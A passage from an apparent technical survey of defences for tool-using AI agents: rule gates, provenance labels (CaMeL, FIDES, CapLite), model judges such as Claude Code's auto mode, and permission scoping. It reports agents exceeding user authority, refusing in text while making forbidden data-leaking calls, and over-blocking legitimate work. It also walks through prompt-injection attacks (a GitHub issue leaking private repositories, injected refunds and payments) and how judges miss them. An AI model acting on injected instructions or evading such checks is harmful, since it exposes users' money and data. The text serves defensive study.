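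AgentSpec, another forerunner from 2025, has its own language for rules, including rules about the order of calls. Its developers tested how well a model could write these rules for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Yu and colleagues cite a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which means the rules' alarms were usually correct, but the rules missed about 29% of the cases they should have caught.

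AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that its developers assembled from known techniques. That is weak evidence that it would block new ones, because the prototype checks for 22 known patterns. Its test on harmless calls is more informative. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500, or 1.2%, all of them database queries with an "or" in their conditions. The check added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call.

The shop is closer to τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents against a written policy with no attacker present. Without a gate, 66.3% of the airline agent's changes to bookings broke a rule, compared with 2.6% with NOMOS. In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline figures depend heavily on a rule that the customer must confirm each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline rate without the gate is 36.8%. The airline agent also made only a third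 as many changes with the gate.

The agent completed 47.6% of airline tasks with the gate and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the agent had to succeed three times out of three, at 37.0% with the gate and 23.0% without it. The gate made no significant difference on retail tasks. When the gate refuses a call, the agent learns which rule it broke, and on the airline tasks the agent often found a permitted way to finish.

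Yu and colleagues also looked for false blocks on τ²-bench. The rule about basic economy flights blocked at least four cabin upgrades that another sentence of the policy permits. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

### How far a guarantee reaches

The main argument for fixed rules is that they can exclude an action altogether. In the study by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of airline runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%, but a company that cannot accept even one wrong transfer needs more than a lower rate. When the researchers put enforceable requirements only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Code that enforced the same requirements removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

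Rules also don't have to recognise an attack to block it. AgentDojo's banking attacks pursue nine goals, but seven depend on who receives the money, and three rules cover all nine. Yu and colleagues wrote extra attacks claiming that the account holder had approved the payment, and none of these got money into the attacker's account. The rules worked equally well with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model.

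The guarantee holds only if every call passes through the gate and the facts the gate uses are true. In the simulated bank, a stranger who sends the user a small payment would appear in the transaction history and so become a permitted recipient. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so the zero in the table does not measure this route.

Writing rules can take a lot of work, although the checks themselves are mostly simple. NOMOS produced its airline rules with 40 requests to a model on the company's own computers, and they did no worse on task success than a hand-written set of 16 rules. But someone still had to list the conditions and write code to evaluate each one, 34 in all for three kinds of business. That is reasonable for an agent with a dozen tools and a settled policy, but much harder for a general assistant. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents that Hong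 and colleagues reviewed had concrete rules that applied to the agent's work as a whole.

Rules are also incomplete. NOMOS drew rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and about half the violations that remained in retail fell under two policy sentences for which it had no rule. Default deny stops calls from getting through such gaps, but it also refuses legitimate work, as ActGov's results on unfamiliar tasks show. A company has to decide which error to accept for each tool. For a shop, it makes sense to refuse payments that no rule covers but allow lookups.

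The hardest objection to answer is that rules cannot express what the user wants. In one AgentDojo test, a user asked the agent to email a particular address, and injected text made it send the user's passport and card numbers there. The rule allowed the email because the user had named the address. In 8 of 288 banking trials, the agent made a payment requested by injected text to someone the user had paid before, which the policy also permits. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested one. A person or a model would have to read the conversation to establish what the user had asked for. A company can still limit the damage with fixed rules, such as a cap of 200 euros on an order's total, which can be enforced without knowing what the customer wants.

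## Checking where a call's arguments came from

Suppose the shop's agent proposes `refund("5120", 120, "DE75512108001245126199")`. The shop should pay if the account number came from the customer's record, but if it came from an email that anyone could have sent, the money may be going to a thief. The call is identical in both cases, so no check on the call alone can tell them apart. The gate also needs the number's provenance, a record of where it came from.

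For this call, the shop's gate can avoid the problem by comparing the number with the customer's record. But many values have no record to compare against. For example, when a customer moves house, the new delivery address appears only in a message, and a stranger could have sent it. The shop would also need a separate comparison for each argument of each tool, whereas a provenance check can apply the same rule to all of them.

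The model is a poor source of information about where a call's arguments came from. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave ten commercial models a deletion tool and a memory record in which a colleague casually asked the agent to clear out some old files. Each model did so in 71 to 150 of its 150 trials. Leong's instructions did not forbid deletion, so the models broke no rule, but they acted on text whose origin they could not verify.

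### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is an older computer security technique in which software labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything computed from that data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft worked out how to apply it to agents.

The software around each tool labels data as it enters. The shop might label its payment records trusted (T) and the text of incoming emails untrusted (U). One order record can have both labels, with T on the order number and U on the seller's note. When the software combines two values, x and y, the result takes the less trusted of their labels. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this operation:

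```
label(result) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

T ⊔ T = T     T ⊔ U = U     U ⊔ U = U
```

The software cannot see which parts of its input a model relied on. It therefore gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the conversation. Before a sensitive call, the gate joins the label on the decision to make the call with the labels on all its arguments, and allows the call only if the result is T. The two refunds then come apart:

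| Step | Number from the customer's record | Number from an email |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request arrives | Conversation is trusted | Conversation is trusted |
| The agent reads the source of the number | Conversation stays trusted | Conversation becomes untrusted |
| The model writes the refund call | Call is trusted | Call is untrusted |
| The gate applies the rule | Allow | Refuse |

Another label can protect secrets by listing who may read a piece of data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The gate allows the agent to send the summary only if every recipient is on both lists.

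ActGov relies on a model to identify where a value came from. Under information-flow control, ordinary code assigns and combines the labels, so persuasive text in an email cannot change the email's label. The company still has to decide correctly which sources to trust.

### The GitHub leak

Developers use GitHub to store code in public and private repositories. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to GitHub through MCP. The attacker filed an issue, a public report about a project, with instructions in its text. When the project's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent followed those instructions, read the owner's private repositories and published information from them in the public repository.

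Each call was well formed and within the agent's permissions. The problem was the source of the instructions, which a provenance check would have tracked. Anyone can file an issue, so its text is untrusted, and so is any decision the agent makes after reading it. A gate that requires a trusted decision would have blocked the publication.

The same rule would also have refused a legitimate bug fix, since fixing a reported bug means acting on what a stranger wrote. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible policy for tools that send data out. It allows a call if the decision to make it is trusted or if every recipient may read the data. A fix based only on public code would pass, because anyone may read that code. Text from a private repository would fail both tests.

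Network isolation would have helped little here, since the agent had to reach GitHub to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly argues that if a company permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

### CaMeL and FIDES

With labels alone, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can't take any more sensitive actions. The two founding designs, both from 2025, reduce this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. They build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

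Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, the privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the environment. It writes a Python program for the whole task, and an interpreter runs it. Suppose a customer asks for a refund to the account given in an earlier email. A simplified program would be:

```python
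email = read_email("latest")
number = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
refund("5120", 120, number)
```

The email can't add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. The email can still supply a thief's account number, so CaMeL's interpreter records that `number` depends on `email`, and a policy can block a refund whose account number came from the email.

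FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. A policy can set different rules for different arguments. For example, it can require a message's recipient to be trusted but accept untrusted text in the body.

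The design also lets the quarantined model give answers too short to hold an instruction. If it can only answer yes or no to "Does this email ask for a meeting?", the email can influence the plan by a single bit, which a company may decide to accept. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

They ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The difference between the two designs appears in the ordinary tasks they completed:

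| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 42% for the basic agent under the same checks and 84% for the unprotected one. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

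The zero depends on good labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company has to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

### Newer designs and their results

CaMeL requires a model that can write a working program for data it has not seen. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough for agents that run on a company's own machines. With one model, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of runs.

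CapLite replaces general provenance tracking with a much simpler test. Before the agent reads anything, the model lists the calls that will change something, and nothing can add to that list later. A call on the list runs only if each argument that determines whom or what it affects exactly matches a value in the user's request. Ordinary code identifies these arguments from the tools' schemas, so the model never writes a security rule.

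Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with CaMeL, the rule system Progent, and two systems that hold the agent to a plan made in advance, IPIGuard and DRIFT. The results below are averages or totals over all 15 models on AgentDojo, with 13,935 attack attempts for each system. The number of tokens determines most of the cost.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
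|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CapLite is secure and adds little overhead, but it completes less than half as many tasks as an unprotected agent. In 43% of its failures on ordinary tasks, the model's initial list omitted a change the task required. Between 8% and 12% of the failures were requests for confirmation, which the test left unanswered. The shop would see many such requests, because a customer who asks for "the 49 euros for order 4417" has given the amount and the order but no account number, and CapLite would not accept the number from the shop's own records without asking the customer. CapLite leaves the text of messages unrestricted, so an injected instruction could influence what an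 email says, but not who receives it.

CaMeL reduces task completion less when agents use stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL also ran much more slowly than defences based on prompts or filters, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

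Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. In their example, a coordinating agent includes text from a website in a request to a messaging agent. The coordinator treats the text as untrusted, but the messaging agent trusts it as part of its user's instructions. An instruction hidden on the website can then add a message to the messaging agent's program, even though CaMeL protects both agents.

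Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. They set no policies on data, so the test covers attempts to change an agent's plan but not to supply a false account number.

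Current models resist many of these attacks. Without CaMeL, none succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model and participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested. For a company that runs a recent model, the main reason to use provenance checks is to protect against attackers who adapt.

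### What a source label can enforce by itself

Leong tested a much cruder use of provenance, in which the source of a request determines whether the agent may act on it. This policy-routing test had 3,750 trials with an attack and 750 with a harmless request, on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, 18.5% of attacks succeeded. Under full enforcement, none succeeded, but the software also blocked every harmless request from a user or a tool for a privileged action.

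The zero is little evidence about the models or about how hard the labels would be to forge. Each request already had a source label when the trial began, and the software blocked requests from disallowed sources before calling the model, so any model would have scored zero. This rule would also block legitimate requests from those sources.

A separate test covered two mechanisms that a deployed system could use. The first adds a code, computed with a secret key, to each stored record so that software can detect forged or altered records. The second is a capability token, a permission that the software issues for one kind of action within a stated scope, such as deleting files in one folder. The model never sees the token, and the gate compares it with the folder named in the model's call.

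Leong ran 1,350 trials with the same three models and real files. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned records before they reached a model. In the other 600 trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside a token's scope, and the gate stopped every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the model named a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it. A check on the path's text alone would have allowed all 34, but the gate caught them because it followed the link before checking the path.

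Unlike the routing rule, the tokens still let the agent do useful work. The agent carried out permitted deletions in 120 of 150 trials, and in 144 of 150 after Leong raised a limit on response length that had cut off some calls. Leong describes the test only as a check that the code works, which is fair because it involved no attacker who adapted to the defence. Leong is the study's only author, has released no code or data, and has withdrawn the main interpretation of an earlier version.

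The tokens did not stop unwanted actions inside the permitted scope. When a properly signed record contained an attacker's request to delete something in the permitted folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. At the shop, a token could permit one refund of up to 49 euros on order 4417, to the account that paid for it. An injected note could still trigger that refund even if the customer had not asked for one.

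### Labels that block useful work

A trusted conversation can become untrusted when the agent reads more data, and further reading can't make it trusted again. An agent that reads widely therefore loses the ability to act. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. The file is untrusted, so FIDES refused the payment, as Costa and colleagues intended. In one Slack task, the agent looked up a list of channels it did not need and was blocked as a result.

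How much a company loses under the rule depends on the work its agent does. Costa and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. These made up 5% of the office tasks but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. The shop's refunds would mostly be easy, because the order number comes from the customer and the rest from the shop's records. The rule would constantly restrict an agent that handles suppliers' invoices.

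Letting a person vouch for the data can recover some of this work. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Once the agent has read it, a person would have to approve each of ten actions. If the person instead endorses the email, its label changes to trusted and the agent can do all ten. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and takes the labels into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed human intervention up to 1.9 times less often than FIDES, and its completion rate without any intervention was up to 9% higher. But the person must read the email carefully, because any instruction they overlook also becomes trusted.

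Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much these systems hinder agents. In benchmarks, every task an unprotected agent completes counts as a success, although many companies would make a person approve its sensitive actions. A protected agent's task counts as a failure if the gate stops the agent even once. If people would otherwise have to approve every payment, a system that automatically clears half of them saves work. The argument is weaker for a company that was going to let the agent act alone.

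Labels can also fail to spread far enough. Suppose a program sets `approved = True` and changes it to `False` only if an email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, `approved` keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and that their own interpreter inherits the problem. FIDES doesn't try to prevent this indirect influence, because a rule strict enough to prevent it would forbid too much.

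*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which looks for indirect influence and for data that returns later from an agent's memory. NeuroTaint scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.52 for FIDES. Its developers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow it was designed to find, so the gap may be smaller on other tests. NeuroTaint analyzes recordings after the agent has finished, which is too late to stop a refund. Agent-Sentry, also from 2026, is closer to the refund problem. It tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced a call's sensitive arguments, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

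CaMeL, FIDES and CapLite all treat the user's request as trusted. This suits an employee's personal assistant better than a shop's agent, whose user is a customer who may be lying. A dishonest customer can type a stranger's order number and their own account number, and both would count as trusted. The shop could treat customers' messages as untrusted for those two values and take both values from the logged-in account instead. It would still have to rely on the customer's word for some claims, such as that an item arrived broken.

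## Using a second model to judge a call

A model judge is a second model that rates a proposed call, or a run of calls, as safe or unsafe. It can apply an instruction such as "send only what the user asked for", which is very hard to write as a condition on a tool's arguments. Written rules did not stop the AgentDojo email that gave away a user's passport and card numbers, because the user had named the address. A judge could compare that email with the user's request and flag the passport number, which nobody had asked for.

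A judge usually receives the user's request, the proposed call and a description of what is forbidden. It may return a single word or a longer verdict. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for coding agents that returns "allow" or "block" with a confidence score and a short reason. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer.

Developers disagree about how much of the history to include. Wu and colleagues give their judge shortened tool results and tell it not to follow any instructions in them. The judge in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain injected text, and the agent's own prose because it could persuade the judge to approve a bad call. In Anthropic's tests, including the removed text made the judge worse at catching an agent that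 exceeded its authority. Giving the judge only the calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

At the shop, this design would leave out evidence that the judge needs. For order A-1043, the judge would see the customer's complaint and a call that refunds 180 euros to an account the customer never mentioned. Customers rarely mention an account in legitimate requests either, because the agent takes it from the order record. The judge has no good way to distinguish this refund from a legitimate one without that record, but giving it the record would also give it the seller's note. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its own design, where the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up if the user never named the job.

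### One call or a whole run

A judge that rates each call before execution can prevent harm, but every rating takes time. *ToolSafe* (2026) criticises two earlier systems whose lengthy reasoning made them too slow for this. A judge can instead rate a run after it finishes. It then has the most evidence, which helps a company test an agent or choose sessions to investigate, but at the shop the money would already be gone. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of this kind, gives each completed run one verdict and does not label individual steps.

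A judge can also rate the next call in light of the earlier ones. When the agent splits the coffee machine refund into 200 and 150 euros, the second call looks wrong only when seen with the first. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on this task. The researchers took successful runs from BFCL, inserted one of 12 types of fault into each, and cut the run off at that point. The judges were more accurate on runs of 15 or more steps than on runs of five, perhaps because the tool descriptions made up less of the input.

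### Skill with text and skill with calls

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 models sold or published as guards, then compared each model's score with its results on other benchmarks. The scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with a test of spotting false statements in text written from structured data, 0.63 with a coding test, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model's record of refusing harmful requests therefore does little to predict how well it will judge calls. The study is weaker evidence that skill with structured data causes good judgement, because it covers at most 20 models, several from one family, and many of the faults it tests for are themselves structural, such as a call to a tool that does not exist.

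The wording of the question also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-14B whether a run was safe or unsafe, it flagged 86% of the harmless runs. When they asked it to choose between "benign" and four named types of risk, it flagged 16% of the harmless runs and caught about 83% of the faults. Two specialised guards, from the Llama and Granite families, made the opposite error on the safe-or-unsafe question, flagging under 3% of harmless runs but also under 20% of unsafe ones. Invented values, such as a made-up account number, were especially hard to spot. The judge with the best balance on the safe-or-unsafe question caught only 18% of them, even when given definitions of the risks.

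*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the call identical and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager withdraws it. The test had 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed all the permitted calls and 72 of the forbidden ones. The researchers included it as a control because it was not designed for this job, but the result shows how a content filter would perform if a company used it as a judge. Two models that received the policy, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly.

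They did worse on 1,215 requests from the published examples of two access-control systems. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten, but gpt-oss-safeguard refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

A judge that blocks many calls may simply be failing to answer. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a verdict with supporting evidence in a set format, it gave no usable verdict in at least 117 of the 160 cases. The gate blocked any call without a usable verdict, so it let through at most two forbidden calls but only 10 to 13 of the 80 permitted ones. With constrained decoding, every verdict was usable, and the gate let through 68 or 69 permitted calls and up to six forbidden ones.

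The same gap between text and calls affects the agent itself. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for fields such as medicine, finance and law, then tried to get them to release protected data. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it called tools to query clinical data and export a document. Even when instructed to check authorisation before every call, the models refused in text but made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs in which it refused (211 of 266), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply but included the actual personal data in the arguments of its call.

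These figures may overstate the contradiction. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message of each run, and in four of the six fields they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden. A model that looked up a record and then withheld it as sensitive would therefore count as a failure. For a refund or a deletion, this hardly matters, because a later refusal does not undo the call. A company that wants to know whether its agent will refuse should test the agent's calls, and a judge should rate those calls regardless of what the agent writes.

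### Effects that the call does not show

Even a judge that reads calls well may lack the facts to rate them. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a common command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another.

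Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container, a closed-off environment on the computer, and records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. The judge receives a summary of these effects. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. On SABER, a benchmark of coding tasks, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On a second set of tasks, which hid the damage inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems. Caper also blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. SABER is the fairer comparison because Wu and colleagues built the second set to expose this weakness.

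Caper disables the network because it cannot reverse anything outside the container. A bank transfer happens outside the container, so the shop could try out a refund this way only if its payment system had a test mode.

### The judge in Claude Code

Auto mode, which handles permissions in Claude Code, is a widely used judge with published error rates. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

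The judge checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Read-only tools skip this check, as do edits to files in the project, which developers can review and reverse. The judge's instructions contain more than twenty prohibitions, including bans on mass deletion and disabling logs, and a company can add its own. The judge also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

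The judge works in two stages. First, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the call, it considers the same input again, this time with reasoning. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
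| Attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls the first would block, so it can release calls but not catch more, which is why false blocks fall and misses rise. The 17% represents about nine actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

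An outside test on ambiguous requests produced much worse figures. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81.0%) that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Some actions never reached the judge, but it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones that did. Another Claude model, with human verification, decided which actions were legitimate, which is often debatable when requests are vague. The two sets of results are compatible if the judge is accurate on ordinary work and less accurate when the user's wishes are unclear.

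Anthropic has since given the judge more information, such as whether code is being sent to a public destination. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the judge with synthetic attacks before and after the change. Anthropic reported in August that the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the judge helps, because only 0.09% succeeded on average without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

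### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and 10 of them are harmful. A judge catches 80% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It stops 8 harmful calls, but it also blocks about 100 of the 9,990 harmless calls. Only 8 of its 108 blocks, or about 7%, are right. If *h* is the share of calls that are harmful, *c* the share of those the judge catches and *f* its false-block rate, then:

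```
share of blocks that are right = h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)
```

The published error rates give the following results if 10 calls in 10,000 are harmful, which is an assumption and not a measured rate:

| Judge | Harmful calls stopped, of 10 | Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
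| Claude Code, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B in TraceSafe, choosing a risk type | 8.3 | 1,603 | 0.5% |

When harmful calls are rare, reducing false blocks raises the share of blocks that are right far more than catching more attacks does. If the judge in the example caught every harmful call, 9% of its blocks would be right. If it still caught 80% of harmful calls but wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless ones, 44% of its blocks would be right.

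A company can also send the judge fewer harmless calls, as Claude Code does. If fixed rules cleared 9,000 harmless lookups, the judge would rate the other 1,000 calls and wrongly block about 10 of them. About 45% of its blocks would then be right. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining calls are harder to judge than lookups.

The effect of a false block depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and the user decides after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the shop instead sent every block to a clerk, the clerk would review 108 calls a day and approve 100 of them, which could lead to approval fatigue.

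### When two layers miss the same calls

A company might hope to make up for a judge's misses by adding another layer. If each layer misses 20% of harmful calls, multiplying the rates gives 4%. But the correct formula for layers A and B is:

```
P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)
```

The last term equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the two layers' errors are independent. Usually some calls are harder than others for every layer. Suppose that 20% of harmful calls are hard, and that each layer misses 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each layer then misses 20% overall (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). Even if their errors are independent within each group, 13% of harmful calls get past both layers (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05²). That is 130 out of 1,000 harmful calls, compared with 40 if the errors were independent across all calls.

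Jing and colleagues' results show this overlap in errors. Of 448 forbidden requests, Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 and gpt-oss-safeguard approved 12. If their errors were independent, both models would have approved about 7 of the same requests. They both approved 11, so adding Qwen3.5-9B to gpt-oss-safeguard stopped only one more request. Anthropic's study of paid testers shows a weaker overlap. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers approved 910 and auto mode allowed 116. If their errors were independent, about 100 commands would have passed both checks, but 110 did. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

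A second layer also adds its own false blocks if either layer can refuse a call. When Jing and colleagues put gpt-oss-safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B, it caught the larger model's only wrong approval but also refused another 171 permitted requests. Those extra refusals might be acceptable for large payments, but not for looking up orders.

Layers are less likely to fail together if they work from different information. Claude Code has a separate filter that scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent. The judge does not receive those results, so text that gets past the filter cannot influence the judge directly. The attacker must also get the agent to make a call that the judge will accept as consistent with the user's request. This is harder, but an attacker can look for harmful calls that the agent will make and the judge will accept, such as a refund to a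 plausible account. A fixed check that the account matches the customer's record would stop that refund however convincing the injected text was. To measure how much a second layer adds, a company has to run both layers on the same harmful calls and count the ones that both miss.

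## Limiting permissions and isolating the agent

Rules, source labels and judges are all ways to check calls that the agent can already make. A company can also use permission scoping to decide in advance what the agent can do. This covers which tools the agent has, which data each tool can reach, whose identity the agent uses, and how long its credentials last. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity.

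### Choosing tools and data

A company can approve a service without approving everything the service can do. The shop's payment provider may offer one connector that issues refunds, pays suppliers and changes the shop's own bank details, but the agent only needs to issue refunds. OpenAI advises companies to treat each connection as a grant of specific powers and to keep a list of those powers.

That list can go out of date even if the shop changes nothing. Under MCP, the harness gets its tools from the server, so a supplier's update can add a new one. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write, and recommends blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them. The shop's harness can do this by passing on only the tools whose names and schemas match an approved list.

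Removing a right from the agent's login is safer than hiding a tool from the model. If the shop deletes the description of `change_price` but the login can still change prices, code that the agent runs may be able to change them directly.

The shop can also limit what a tool returns. The note that redirected the 180-euro refund was in a field of the order record. If `read_order` leaves that field out, this attack can't reach the model. But the model would also miss legitimate notes, such as one saying that a seller has already sent a replacement.

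When access is read-only by default, someone has to grant the agent each tool that changes anything. This prevents deletions and payments but not leaks. OpenAI warns that an agent with access to sensitive data can disclose it once the agent can also send messages outside the company. A reviewer therefore has to consider tools in combination, and the number of pairs rises from three with three tools to 190 with 20.

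### Whose name is on the call

Suppose the shop's clerks and its agent all use the same login, `service-desk`, for the payment system. After the refund to the seller's account, the log contains this line:

```
14:02  refund 180.00 EUR  order A-1043  by service-desk
```

If a shop's clerks and its agent share a login, the shop can't tell which of them made a payment. If it suspects the agent and changes the password, it locks out the clerks as well. The login also needs every permission that any of its users needs, so if one clerk may pay suppliers, the agent can too. Security software can't easily tell them apart either. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that when an agent pays a vendor twice under an employee's login, the software registers an authorised user doing an authorised task.

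In many companies, agents use shared credentials or their creator's access, according to *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), an article from the industry nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance. This makes it unclear who is responsible for the agent and who should respond when it does something wrong.

An agent with an identity of its own leaves a more useful record:

```
14:02  refund 180.00 EUR  order A-1043  by agent refunds-1  for customer 8812  task 5531
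```

The shop can now suspend only `refunds-1` and look up the conversation that led to the payment. OpenAI recommends that logs connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its result.

An agent can also carry the rights of the person it works for. In VentureBeat (2026), Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, argues that an agent acting for someone should never have more privileges than that person. Adding the limits of the agent and the task gives:

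```
rights for a call = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope
```

The symbol ∩ means a call needs permission from all three. If the order system applies this rule, a customer who types a stranger's order number gets an error, because customers may view only their own orders. CaMeL, FIDES and CapLite would have treated that number as trusted.

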